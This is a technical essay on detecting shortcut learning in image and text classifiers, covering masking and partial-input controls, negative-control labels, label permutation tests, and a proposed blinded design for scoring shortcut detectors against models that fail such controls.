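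Some of that information is legitimate. An enlarged heart is one of the five conditions, and the heart remains partly visible when only the lungs are covered. Effusion can also show outside the lung outline. To check for such signs, Sourget and colleagues asked a radiology resident to read X-rays with and without the lungs. Without the lungs, the resident found only 2 of the 35 cases where a condition was present, one of which was an enlarged heart. This check is useful, but it shows only that one doctor couldn't see a legitimate sign in most cases.

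For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images *without* the lungs than on images with *only* the lungs. With only the lungs visible, AUCs for three of the conditions were near or below chance.

The networks may have performed badly on lungs-only images because they were never trained on images of lungs against a black background, so the poor performance doesn't show that they ignored the lungs. Their internal representations clustered by type of masking, and those of full images were less similar to those of lungs-only images (0.76, where 1 is identical) than to those of images without the lungs (0.90).

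Good performance on images with the lungs covered is stronger evidence. Covered images look strange, but that alone doesn't separate sick patients from healthy ones, so if the cover doesn't leak the label, the network's output must depend on something outside the covered area. This doesn't show how much the network relies on that information in ordinary images, since it might use the edges of an image only when it can't find the lungs. An evaluator could reduce this problem by replacing the lungs with those of a healthy patient, provided that the edit leaves no visible seam.

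### Shortcuts inside the covered region

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to diagnose glaucoma. The relevant region is the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The results for networks trained and tested on the same version were:

| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full image | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
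| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| No disc, exact outline | 0.58 |
| No disc, rectangle | 0.44 |

Covering the disc brought performance close to chance, so this control gave little evidence of a shortcut. However, there were so few photographs that the networks might have failed to learn a weak shortcut.

Doctors look at the proportions of the disc because its overall size doesn't indicate glaucoma. The disc-only networks, however, were evidently sensitive to size. In a further test, the researchers changed the size of the masks for only one of the two classes, and these networks' AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest change. This sensitivity may explain why they did better than networks that saw the whole photograph, since the exact outline shows the disc's size clearly.

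Covering a region can't expose a shortcut inside it. If the arthritis network relied on a metal implant in the joint, covering the joint would hide the implant too, so the test would miss that reliance.

### Giving a text model part of its input

Text datasets allow a cleaner version of the same test, because an evaluator can delete a sentence without leaving a gap in the input. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure, which is to remove part of the input from every training and test example, then train and test a new model on what remains. Evaluators of language models run a related test by showing the model only the answer choices of a multiple-choice question.

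Feng and colleagues used SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with the same three labels as MNLI. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 88.3% for one that saw both and about 33% for guessing. Because whether one sentence implies another depends on both, the writers of the second sentences had evidently left clues to the label in their wording.

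If a model does well when given only part of the input, a shortcut is available, but a model that sees the full input may not rely on it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this by taking examples that a partial-input model got right and editing the context it had not seen so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could follow the edited context, even though the shortcut still pointed to the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the comparison to more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on partial-input shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

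Metadata can serve as the partial input too. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) audited a widely used collection of real and fake news articles. A classifier that saw only each article's subject field had an F1 score of 1.000, because every real article had one of two subject labels and every fake article had one of six others.

Most news classifiers never see the subject field, so they can't rely on it directly. The result still matters because it shows that the real and fake articles in the collection also differ in publisher and topic, which the text may reveal in other ways. Verma removed the metadata, the duplicate articles, and the name of the news agency that appeared in 99.2% of the real articles. This lowered a text classifier's F1 score only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. But when Verma tested models trained on this collection on a different collection, their AUCs were only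 0.54 to 0.57. Removing the obvious clues had left differences in writing style that predicted the labels only within the original collection.

### Why a failed partial-input model does not clear a dataset

If a model trained on part of the input does no better than chance, that part alone probably contains no shortcut that this model could learn. A shortcut may still require both parts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding one of three code words to the first sentence of each pair and one of three others to the second. The two words together determined the label:

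| | Second sentence has B | Second sentence has D | Second sentence has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First sentence has A** | Implies | Neither | Contradicts |
| **First sentence has C** | Contradicts | Implies | Neither |
| **First sentence has E** | Neither | Contradicts | Implies |

Each label appears once in every row and column, so knowing one code word leaves all three labels equally likely. A model given both words can predict every label correctly without using the meaning of either sentence, but no partial-input test would find this shortcut.

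Feng and colleagues looked for a natural case by giving the second-sentence model one more word, the last noun of the first sentence. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a 15% reduction in errors. They consider the noun useless to a human reader, so they count this as a shortcut that the usual test misses. That is debatable, because a noun such as "train" can be weak but legitimate evidence about whether a child is playing with toys. The code words are more convincing evidence that the usual test can miss a shortcut.

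The same thing could happen in radiographs. Suppose a hospital puts its tag on the left side of the image for arthritic right knees and healthy left knees, and on the right side for healthy right knees and arthritic left knees. The tag's position then predicts arthritis only if the network can also identify which knee is in the image. If the cover hides which knee it is, a network that relies on the combination of tag position and knee will pass the test.

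### Predicting a label that the image should not contain

An evaluator can also leave the image intact and change the label. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided certain foods and drinks. The AUC was 0.63 for avoiding refried beans and 0.73 for avoiding beer. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, the training set contained more than 25,000 X-rays, and the researchers rejected any "hidden truth about beans or beer" in people's knees.

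Hill and colleagues attributed the predictions to several confounding variables that the images revealed. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, lists differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers, and says a network could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. The researchers tried to remove such clues by processing the images, but had little success. According to Hill, a network prevented from learning one clue would learn another that it had previously ignored.

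*Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024), a related paper from the same group, explains how the clinic could matter. The group used X-rays from the same source, a long-running American study of knee arthritis, and predicted the clinic with over 95% accuracy. Patients' demographics and outcomes also differed between clinics.

Differences of this kind can easily produce an AUC like the one for beans. Suppose two clinics X-ray equal numbers of patients, and 60% of patients at the first avoid beans but only 30% at the second. Two-thirds of the patients who avoid beans come from the first clinic, compared with 36% of those who eat them. A network that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.5 + (0.67 − 0.36)/2, or about 0.65.

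These were new networks trained on dietary labels, so the results show that the X-rays contain traces of the acquisition process, but not that any arthritis network uses them.

### Whether diet is a valid control label

A control label works only if it can't be predicted from the legitimate content of the image. Even a label that seems absurd, such as whether someone avoids beans or beer, may not meet this condition. People who avoid beer, for example, may differ from others in age, sex and body weight, and an X-ray can show all three through the size and condition of the bones and the thickness of the soft tissue. A network could therefore predict who avoids beer partly from anatomy, without using cues from the clinic or the X-ray machine.

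The same characteristics are relevant to arthritis. *Spatially resolved longitudinal changes in tibial subchondral trabecular bone texture* includes age, sex and body mass index among its clinical variables for predicting new knee arthritis in the same study population. They also vary widely in that population. According to *Predicting Total Knee Replacement from Symptomology and Radiographic Structural Change*, the study recruited people aged 45 to 75, with upper weight limits of 130 kg for men and 114 kg for women. An AUC of 0.73 for beer may therefore be partly due to characteristics that an arthritis network should be allowed to use.

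This weakens diet as a negative control for an arthritis network, because the network could fail the control without using a shortcut, for example by inferring beer drinking from body weight. Hill and colleagues' warning still holds, since it was about researchers who claim to have discovered new medical information in images, and a network that makes this inference has not found a direct sign of beer drinking in the knee.

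An evaluator can account for this by measuring how well age, sex and weight predict the control label without the image, as Sourget and colleagues did for lung conditions. If these three variables alone give an AUC of 0.70 for beer, an image network's 0.73 is weak evidence of a shortcut. If they give 0.55, most of the network's signal comes from something else. A stricter test is to check whether the image still predicts the label among patients of the same sex and similar age and weight. Choosing a label less closely related to the body, such as appointment time, would avoid much of the problem.

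### Comparing permitted and impermissible predictions

The evaluator can check whether a deployed network's arthritis scores predict a control label such as the hospital. Some association is harmless, because even a sound network's scores will predict the hospital if one hospital treats more arthritis. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a relative standard, under which a model should predict its intended outcomes better than an outcome it is not meant to predict.

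Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ be permitted outcomes and $\tilde Y$ an impermissible one. The requirement, which Coston calls loss discriminance, is

$$E[L_{\tilde Y}] > E[L_{Y_j}] \quad \text{for every } j = 1, \dots, M$$

where $L$ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is. The test has three steps:

1. On one part of the data, the evaluator fits a separate curve for each outcome that converts the model's score into a probability of that outcome. This is calibration, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.
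2. On the rest of the data, the evaluator calculates each person's loss for each outcome. With log loss, this is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Giving 0.8 to something that happens costs 0.22, and giving it 0.2 costs 1.61.
3. The evaluator tests whether the impermissible outcome tends to have the higher loss. If there are several permitted outcomes, this involves ranking the losses within each person and comparing the average rank with what random shuffling produces.

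The default assumption is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as a permitted one. A model passes only if there is good evidence against this assumption. Failing is inconclusive, because the assumption may be true or the sample may be too small to show that it is false.

Coston applied the test to law-school admissions. The model used admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender (*p* ≈ 0), which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of students. It did not pass for race (*p* ≈ 1), which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students. A version trained to hide race didn't pass either.

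### How common each outcome is affects the test

The result for race needs careful interpretation because 93% of students in the data were classified as white. After calibration, a score containing no information would give every student a 93% probability of being white and a 50% probability of above-median first-year grades. Its average log loss would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would seem to predict race much better. Calibration doesn't correct for this, and both the original model and the version trained to hide race passed when Coston skipped the calibration step.

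The original model's AUC also supports Coston's conclusion about it. AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is, and it was 0.89 for race and between 0.63 and 0.76 for the permitted outcomes. The failure of the version trained to hide race is less convincing evidence, because a useless score would also have failed.

The same problem can make the test too easy. If 5% of patients have a disease and half of all patients come from one hospital, a useless score has a loss of 0.20 for the disease and 0.69 for the hospital, so it passes. An evaluator could instead measure how much the model reduces each loss below that of a constant guess. A useless score would reduce neither loss, so it could not pass.

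Coston's second example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The permitted outcome was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. The score passed for neither, with a *p*-value of about 1 for age and 0.0255 for race, just above the threshold of 0.025 that Coston used to allow for testing two outcomes. The AUCs were close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race. Fewer than a third of the defendants were under 25, which probably also contributed to the age result.

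Coston uses this case to show that a score could predict re-arrest well enough to pass the test and still be unfit for its purpose. Re-arrest is a poor stand-in for crime because it depends on whom the police arrest. The data also exclude defendants who stayed in detention, although courts use the score for them too.

The relative standard may also miss a model that relies on a shortcut for some of its accuracy, although it can expose one that mostly predicts the wrong thing. For example, a network that depends partly on a hospital tag would pass if it still predicted arthritis better than it predicted the hospital.

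### Permuting the labels of whole patients or strains

The last kind of control assigns labels at random and checks whether a network can learn them as well as the real ones. Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, designed such a test for biomedical datasets with many images from few sources. For example, a study of antibiotic resistance might photograph thousands of bacteria from only ten strains. All the bacteria in a strain have the same label, so a network could learn to recognise each strain and memorise its label. It would then score well on new images of the same strains without having found any general sign of resistance.

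The researchers permute the labels among strains, so that every image in a strain still shares a label, and train a new network for each permutation. The *p*-value is the share of these networks that are at least as accurate as the one trained on the real labels. A high value means random groupings of the strains are about as easy to learn as the real one.

| Task | Accuracy | *p* | Smallest possible *p* |
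|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial resistance, ten strains | 72.0% | 0.31 | 0.004 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative, ten strains | 76.1% | 0.34 | 0.008 |
| Two species, nine strains | 77.0% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Methicillin resistance, three networks | 70.4–80.2% | 0.8–1.0 | 0.1 |

Accuracy was well above 50% in every row, but only the species task gave a *p*-value below 0.05. The methicillin data came from five strains, which allow only ten permutations, so the *p*-value for that task could not have fallen below 0.05. A weak network can also produce a high *p*-value. On a different task, the *p*-value was 0.105 with a simple network and 0.001 with an improved one trained on the same data.

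A low *p*-value doesn't rule out shortcuts. In one demonstration, Wadduwage and colleagues divided ten types of clothing into two groups and tinted the images in one group red. Without the tint, a network was 93.7% accurate and *p* was 0.41. With the strongest tint, accuracy was 100% and *p* fell to 0.004. The researchers treat the tint as the true signal, but it could equally represent a hospital tag. The test can distinguish learning a clue shared by a whole class from memorising individual strains, but someone still has to judge whether the shared clue is legitimate.

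Permuting the labels also requires retraining, so it tests the data and the training method instead of the deployed network. Shuffling labels to build null cases for a detector has a different purpose, which is to find out what the detector reports about a network trained on those labels.

### A checklist for choosing a control

1. **Name the hidden process.** List what could differ between classes during data collection, such as the hospital, machine, year or staff. It isn't necessary to know what visible trace each one leaves.
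2. **Choose the procedure.** Retrain on the control to learn whether a shortcut is available. Query the deployed model to learn whether it may rely on one.
3. **Look for legitimate routes.** Ask an expert to diagnose the covered inputs. For a control label, measure how well facts such as age, sex and weight predict it without the image.
4. **Check the cover for leaks.** Train a model on the covers alone. If their size, shape or position predicts the label, use the same cover for everyone.
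5. **Check that the control shares the bias.** A model should be able to recognise the hospital from the covered images, or the control label should differ between hospitals.
6. **Try the control on a planted shortcut.** Train a model that relies on a tag and confirm that it fails the control. A control that misses an obvious tag is unlikely to find a subtle one.
7. **Use controls with different blind spots.** A cover over the joint misses shortcuts inside the joint and those that combine the joint with the background. A control label leaves the image whole and may catch them.
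8. **Adjust for how common each outcome is.** Compare every loss with that of a constant guess before comparing losses with each other.
9. **Set the rule for failure in advance.** Base the sample size on the number of independent patients or strains, because thousands of images from five strains are still only five strains.

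## Scoring a detector on models that fail a negative control

Planted shortcuts test a detector only on problems that somebody has already imagined. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, describes a typical case. Boland and colleagues detect shortcuts by counting how many layers a network needs before its prediction stops changing, since a shortcut can make an image easier to classify. They tested the method by adding small red squares and curved lines to images, including chest X-rays. The survey notes that this test doesn't show whether the method works on natural shortcuts, such as signs of which hospital an image came from.

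A model that fails a negative control can serve as a natural test case for a shortcut detector. Suppose the arthritis network still separates arthritic from healthy patients when a cover hides the joint, and the evaluator has ruled out legitimate signs in the rest of the image. The network must be using a shortcut that nobody planted. It is an unlabelled positive case, so a good detector should report a shortcut in it, although the evaluator can't say in advance which one. *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022) recommends similar controls for models that analyse tissue slides, such as training a cancer model on only the tissue-free parts of each slide. If that model does well, the cause could be the hospital, the scanner or the date when staff prepared the slide.

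No published study appears to have scored shortcut detectors on models that fail a negative control, so the design below is a proposal, though parts of it have precedents.

### Sorting the models and running the detector

The design needs two teams:

1. The control team collects models that other people trained in the ordinary way, preferably for similar tasks and with similar architectures.
2. It chooses the controls, fixes the rule for failure, and sorts the models into those that fail and those that pass.
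3. The detector team, which doesn't know how any model did, runs the detector on all of them with the same settings and hands over its reports.
4. The control team compares the reports with the control results. It then neutralises each reported feature and runs the control again.

Blinding the team to which models failed the control matters most when a person must interpret the detector's output. In the dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues, users who saw TCAV scores gave even normal models a lower median rating when they knew about possible spurious signals. A team that knew which models had failed could create a difference between them and the passing models just by examining them more closely.

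The controls should query the deployed model, because retraining shows only whether a shortcut is available. If the control team sorted models by the results of retrained controls, the failing group would include models that don't rely on the available shortcut, and the detector would lose points for correctly reporting nothing.

A model can also fail a control without using a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026) looks for shortcuts in multiple-choice benchmarks by having three language models answer without seeing the question. Models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the choices alone, but slightly less accurate on questions BenchMarker flagged for shortcuts than on the rest, so the two groups of questions evidently differ. Some success without the question may come from legitimate reasoning about the choices.

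Tests that can only clear a model, such as Coston's, are unsuitable for choosing the failing group, because sound models may also fail them. The control team could instead count a model as failing only if the whole confidence interval for its control AUC lies above a limit such as 0.55, and set unclear cases aside.

Text classifiers are probably the easiest models to try the design on, because the control team can delete one sentence of a pair and query the model with the other. Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline would be a suitable detector, since it proposes its own candidate features. It first screens each feature on real examples that contain it but don't have the label it usually accompanies. The feature goes on to the editing stage only if the model predicts that label for these examples more often than it does when the feature is absent.

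### Comparing how often the detector reports a shortcut

Suppose the detector reports a shortcut in 14 of 20 models that fail the control and in 5 of 20 that pass it. The rates are 70% (95% interval 46% to 88%) and 25% (9% to 49%), a gap of 45 percentage points (about 14 to 66). A gap this large would be unlikely if the detector's reports were unrelated to the control. A detector that reports a shortcut in every model would have a gap of zero.

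The intervals assume 40 independent models. Twenty fine-tuned copies of one network might share a single shortcut and so provide little more evidence than one model. The groups should also match in image quality, architecture and accuracy. Otherwise, a detector that reacts to blurry images, for example, might separate the groups only because blurry images are more common among the failing models.

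Models that pass the control may still rely on a shortcut, so 70% and 25% are not necessarily the detector's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. If five of the passing models rely on metal implants that the cover hides, and the detector reports implants in those five, all five reports are correct.

A little algebra shows what the gap does measure. Let $q_F$ and $q_P$ be the shares of failing and passing models that rely on at least one shortcut. Let $s$ be the probability that the detector reports something in a model that relies on a shortcut, and $f$ the probability that it does so in a model that doesn't. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the two reporting rates are

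$$r_F = q_F s + (1-q_F) f, \qquad r_P = q_P s + (1-q_P) f$$

and the gap is

$$r_F - r_P = (q_F - q_P)(s - f)$$

If every failing model and no passing model relies on a shortcut, then $s = 0.70$ and $f = 0.25$. If 90% of failing models and 30% of passing models rely on one, the same results give $s = 0.775$ and $f = 0.025$, a much better detector. The control team can't tell from the reporting rates which case holds. The team could estimate $f$ from null cases, but that would still leave two equations with three unknowns: $s$ and the shares of failing and passing models that rely on a shortcut.

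Since $q_F - q_P$ can't exceed 1, the gap is a lower bound on $s - f$. In this example, $s - f$ must be at least 0.45, or at least 0.14 at the lower end of the interval. The bound assumes that $s$ and $f$ are equal across groups. This could easily be false, because models that fail a control may rely on stronger shortcuts, which are easier to detect.

Even $s$ does not measure sensitivity to individual shortcuts, since a detector gets full credit for reporting patient age in a network that actually fails because of a hospital tag. Checking whether the report explains the failure requires a different measure.

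### How much of the control signal a report explains

The control team can neutralise the reported feature and see how much of the control signal disappears. Suppose the arthritis network has an AUC of 0.73 on radiographs with the joint covered, and the detector reports the hospital tag. The team erases the tag from every covered radiograph, and the AUC falls to 0.60. If $A_0$ is the AUC before erasure and $A_1$ the AUC after it, the share explained is

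$$E = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0 - 0.5} = \frac{0.73 - 0.60}{0.73 - 0.50} = 0.57$$

The tag explains 57% of the excess over chance. The other 43% points to something the detector didn't report, unless the covered images still contain legitimate evidence or the erasure was incomplete. Tests that only check the detector's reports can't provide this kind of evidence about a missed shortcut.

A precise estimate requires many patients. With 200 arthritic and 200 healthy patients, the 95% interval around the AUC of 0.60 runs from about 0.545 to 0.655, so the share explained could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, even if 0.73 were exact. The team should resample patients and recalculate both AUCs each time, because the same patients contribute to both.

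*Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested three explanations for how language models answer multiple-choice questions from the choices alone: they had memorised the questions, they used patterns in the choices, or they guessed the missing question. It found no evidence of memorisation. In several cases, the appeal of each choice on its own couldn't account for the models' accuracy, which suggested that they compared the choices.

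The published work closest to the full measure is probably *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which studies VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about indoor videos. The correct answer to over half of the counting questions is "2". A model fine-tuned on similar questions scored 44.7 without seeing the videos. The researchers filtered out questions with predictable answers, 54% of the total, and this blind score fell to 32.0.

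Before fine-tuning, the model's blind score was 25.9 on all the questions and 20.3 on those left after filtering. Fine-tuning therefore added 18.8 points on the full set and 11.7 on the filtered set, so filtering removed about 38% of the learned blind advantage. Some of that drop is automatic, because removing the questions that are easiest to guess lowers any blind score. Brown, Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing the same share of questions at random. The gap between scores with and without video widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points after filtering, but stayed at 12.4 on average after random removal.

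They also tried an automated version on MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions in which they had found few learnable patterns. Removing 100 questions raised the gap from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random removal (4.62 to 8.75). They acknowledge that this is a weak test, because the same model's gap also barely changed on VSI-Bench, where the patterns were strong. A team measuring the share explained should confirm that its procedure works on a model with a planted shortcut.

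### When the share explained misleads

The share explained can be badly wrong even with unlimited data. In these invented cases, the network uses the hospital tag and the dark border that a scanner leaves around the image:

| How the network uses them | AUC before | AUC without the tag | Share explained by the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both add moderate, independent evidence | 0.73 | 0.60 | 57% |
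| They always agree | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0% |
| Both add strong, independent evidence | 0.998 | 0.921 | 15% |
| Only their combination is informative | 0.73 | 0.50 | 100% |

When the tag and border always agree, either one is enough to separate the images. Suppose the tag moves the network's score up or down by 2, and the border moves it by 1 in the same direction. Images score 3 or −3 before the team erases the tag and 1 or −1 afterwards. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which does not change, so a correct report of the tag appears worthless. The team should therefore also report the gap between the scores, which falls by two-thirds, from 6 to 2.

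*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found the same problem in image networks with eight planted shortcuts. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions detected nothing in three of five training runs, while a test that measured changes in the score detected all eight shortcuts.

The last two rows of the table show that the features' individual shares don't necessarily sum to their combined share. With strong independent evidence, the tag and the border each explain 15% when erased alone but 100% when erased together. When only the combination is informative, each explains 100% when erased alone. The team can erase the reported features in every possible order and average each feature's contribution, which gives the tag and the border 50% each in both cases. Eight reported features would require testing 256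 combinations, so for long lists, measuring the share explained by all the reported features together is more practical.

Retraining creates a different problem, because a new network trained on covered radiographs without tags may learn the border instead and reach an AUC of 0.71. The tag would then seem to explain only 9%, even if the deployed network used nothing else. Hill and colleagues saw this kind of substitution in their knee X-rays. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* that training methods meant to reduce reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. In one of their datasets, which shows city and country cars, both the background and an object beside the car usually match the label. When Alavi applied a standard correction method to these images, it closed the accuracy gap for unusual backgrounds but widened the gap for unusual objects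 to 16.4 points.

Such a change can occur even if the network doesn't rely more on the other shortcut. In Alavi's linear model, each feature counts toward a class with a fixed weight. Suppose the knee has weight 1 and the tag and border have weight 2 each. If the knee and tag indicate the right class but the border indicates the wrong one, the total is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1 and the network is correct. Without the tag, the total is −1 and the network is wrong, although the border's weight hasn't changed. To measure what the deployed network uses, the team should keep the network's weights fixed and edit only the images.

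Erasing a tag may leave a smudge that lowers the control AUC for reasons unrelated to the tag. The team can estimate this effect with a placebo edit, such as erasing an equally large patch elsewhere. If the placebo lowers the AUC from 0.73 to 0.70, only 0.10 of the original 0.13 fall is due to the tag, and the share explained is 43% instead of 57%.

The placebo has to resemble the real edit closely. Alavi's procedure initially used simple pixel changes as the baseline for comparing edits, and it wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos, such as swapping a background for another of the same type. When Alavi changed the baseline to edits of the same kind as those being tested, the procedure confirmed none. Edits can also fail to make the intended change. In the same study, only 14% to 43% of the AI-generated edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background. An evaluator who didn't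 notice this would underestimate the share explained.

The measure also gives high scores to vague reports. A detector that reports "everything outside the joint" would explain 100% of the signal, because neutralising that region leaves a blank image. The control team should decide beforehand how specific a report has to be, and compare each report with random features of the same size.

### Epidemiologists compare methods by the bias that remains

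Neutralising a reported shortcut and repeating the control resembles how epidemiologists adjust for suspected confounders and check how much bias remains. *How to compare instrumental variable and conventional regression analyses* (Davies, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) uses this approach to compare two analyses of varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. The data included 52,981 patients who received varenicline and 122,159 who received nicotine replacement.

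Conventional regression adjusts for recorded differences between the patients. An instrumental-variable analysis uses a variable, called an instrument, that affects which treatment patients receive but has no other connection to their health. Here the instrument was the treatment the doctor had prescribed to the previous patient. The control outcome was urinary tract infection, which varenicline should not affect. The regression associated varenicline with fewer infections, while the instrumental-variable analysis found little evidence of an association. According to the researchers, the simplest explanation is that unrecorded differences in health biased only the regression.

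Instrumental-variable estimates are less precise, however, so a method can seem unbiased just because its interval is wide, or seem biased by chance. Davies and colleagues simulated a valid instrument and ten irrelevant patient characteristics. Judged by point estimates alone, the instrumental-variable analysis looked more biased than the regression, but the confidence intervals showed that the differences were consistent with chance. Similarly, if one detector explains 57% of a control signal and another explains 40%, the evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference before ranking them.

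Schuemie describes a much larger comparison of many methods on 200 negative controls and 600 synthetic positive controls in four health databases. Several methods distinguished the two types of control well, but most methods in most settings too often found effects where there were none.

### Synthetic negative-control exposures

*Tuning LASSO Models for Propensity Score Weighting* (Wyss, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial negative controls to check for remaining bias. A propensity score is the probability that a person receives a treatment, given their recorded characteristics. Researchers use it to weight treated and untreated people so that the groups are comparable. They often estimate it with LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weak coefficients to zero. They usually choose the amount of shrinkage that gives the best predictions, but this can shrink coefficients so much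 that confounding remains.

To test whether a given analysis removes the confounding, the researchers:

1. fit a LASSO model that predicts who received the real treatment;
2. keep only the untreated people, and resample them until the group is as large as the original study;
3. assign a fake treatment at random, with odds proportional to the predicted odds of the real one;
4. run the analysis on the fake treatment.

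The fake treatment depends on the same recorded characteristics as the real one but can't affect anyone, so any estimated effect is bias.

Wyss and colleagues tried this on two types of simulated study in which the real treatment had no effect. One had between 5,000 and 40,000 people and 1,000 recorded characteristics, 100 of which influenced both treatment and outcome. The other had between 1,000 and 10,000 people and ten characteristics with more complicated relationships. They simulated each study 500 times and created 500 fake-treatment groups from each simulated dataset.

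Choosing the LASSO setting that best balanced the treated and untreated groups left less bias than choosing the one that predicted best. The fake treatments showed the same pattern. Their estimates of the bias were too low, especially in small samples, but their estimates of the percentage of the original bias that each method left were close to the true values. The usual check, whether differences between the groups are below 0.1, was less informative. In the first type of study, weighting with the best-predicting model brought the differences well below this limit, but the estimated effect could still have a large bias.

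The percentage of bias remaining is analogous to one minus the share explained, so these results suggest that relative figures may be more trustworthy than absolute ones. However, the fake treatments reproduce only confounding from characteristics that the researchers recorded and the first LASSO model captured, so they resemble planted shortcuts. Models that fail a real negative control could also reveal differences that nobody had recorded, as urinary infections could in the varenicline study.

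Wyss and colleagues recommend using the fake treatments to screen out biased analyses but not to choose the best one, partly because researchers could favour methods that happen to suit the synthetic data. Developers who tuned a detector to explain one control signal would run a similar risk, so they should keep some models and controls for a final test.

### Shortcuts that the control doesn't touch

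Both measures apply only to shortcuts that affect the chosen control. A control that masks the relevant object would miss a shortcut like the watermark that Li and colleagues found across the centre of many ImageNet photographs of cartons, because masking the carton would hide the watermark too. A control that tests whether arthritis scores predict the hospital will miss any shortcut that is equally common at every hospital.

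A detector could therefore explain 100% of the signal in every failing model and still miss most of the shortcuts those models use. Suppose a network uses a tag outside the joint and an implant inside it. Erasing the tag lowers the covered-image AUC to 0.50, and the implant never enters the calculation. Adding a control label associated with implants might reveal it, but an evaluator would know to choose that label only if they already suspected implants or something related to them. The evaluator should report results separately for each control, because a detector that explains signals outside the joint may do much worse on those inside it.

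## Checking each reported shortcut on the model

A detector's precision is easier to measure than its sensitivity, because measuring precision doesn't require a list of the model's true shortcuts. Each report is a hypothesis that the evaluator can test on the model, such as "this network relies on the hospital tag". A few reports give only a rough estimate. If six of eight hold up, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 35% to 97%, compared with 59% to 87% if 30 of 40 do.

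The check has four steps:

1. **State the report so that it could turn out false.** "The network looks at the edges of the image" is too vague. "Erasing the hospital tag lowers the predicted probability of arthritis" specifies the feature, the change and the direction.
2. **Fix the threshold in advance.** The evaluator might require an average fall of at least 0.05. Without a threshold, a fall of 0.01 could count as a success or a failure.
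3. **Test on new examples, or change the feature and see what happens.** Detectors search for striking patterns, and some of these are due to chance. Testing on the same data would confirm the chance patterns too.
4. **Mix in random reports.** If 30% of randomly chosen features also pass the check, a pass rate of 75% is less impressive than it looks. The person doing the checking shouldn't know which reports are random.

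### Testing hypotheses on new photographs

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this for slice discovery, where an algorithm groups a model's errors and a person describes what each group has in common. The model was an image network that recognised objects in COCO photographs, and the researchers planted no errors in it.

Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced 40 slices of photographs in which the model often failed to detect a particular object, such as broccoli or a giraffe. Another 20 slices, used as a baseline, contained randomly chosen errors by the model. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices and wrote a hypothesis about each, without knowing where the slices came from. This gave 180 hypotheses, one of which was that the model does badly on broccoli on pizza.

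To check a hypothesis, the researchers used another model to rank photographs by how well they matched the description, then picked up to 40 true matches by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 percentage points below accuracy on typical photographs of the same object.

| Source of the slice | Hypotheses correct | Average number of images matching the hypothesis, out of 20 |
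|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

The difference between PlaneSpot's 49% and the 35% scored by students who saw only random errors was not statistically significant. Without that baseline, 49% would look like a moderate success. Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had found more of the planted blind spots than Domino in SpotCheck, the test with synthetic images, so SpotCheck's ranking of the two methods may not carry over to natural errors.

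The percentages cover only the 136 hypotheses for which the researchers found at least 15 matching photographs. Of these, 70 (51%) were correct. Including the 44 unchecked hypotheses, the overall figure could range from 39% if all of them were wrong to 63% if all were right.

### Why a coherent slice can mislead

Earlier researchers often judged slices by coherence, meaning how many of a slice's images fit a single description. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between a slice's coherence and whether the hypothesis about it was correct (rank correlation 0.06). When at least 15 of the 20 images in a Domino or PlaneSpot slice matched the hypothesis, the hypothesis was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses about Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

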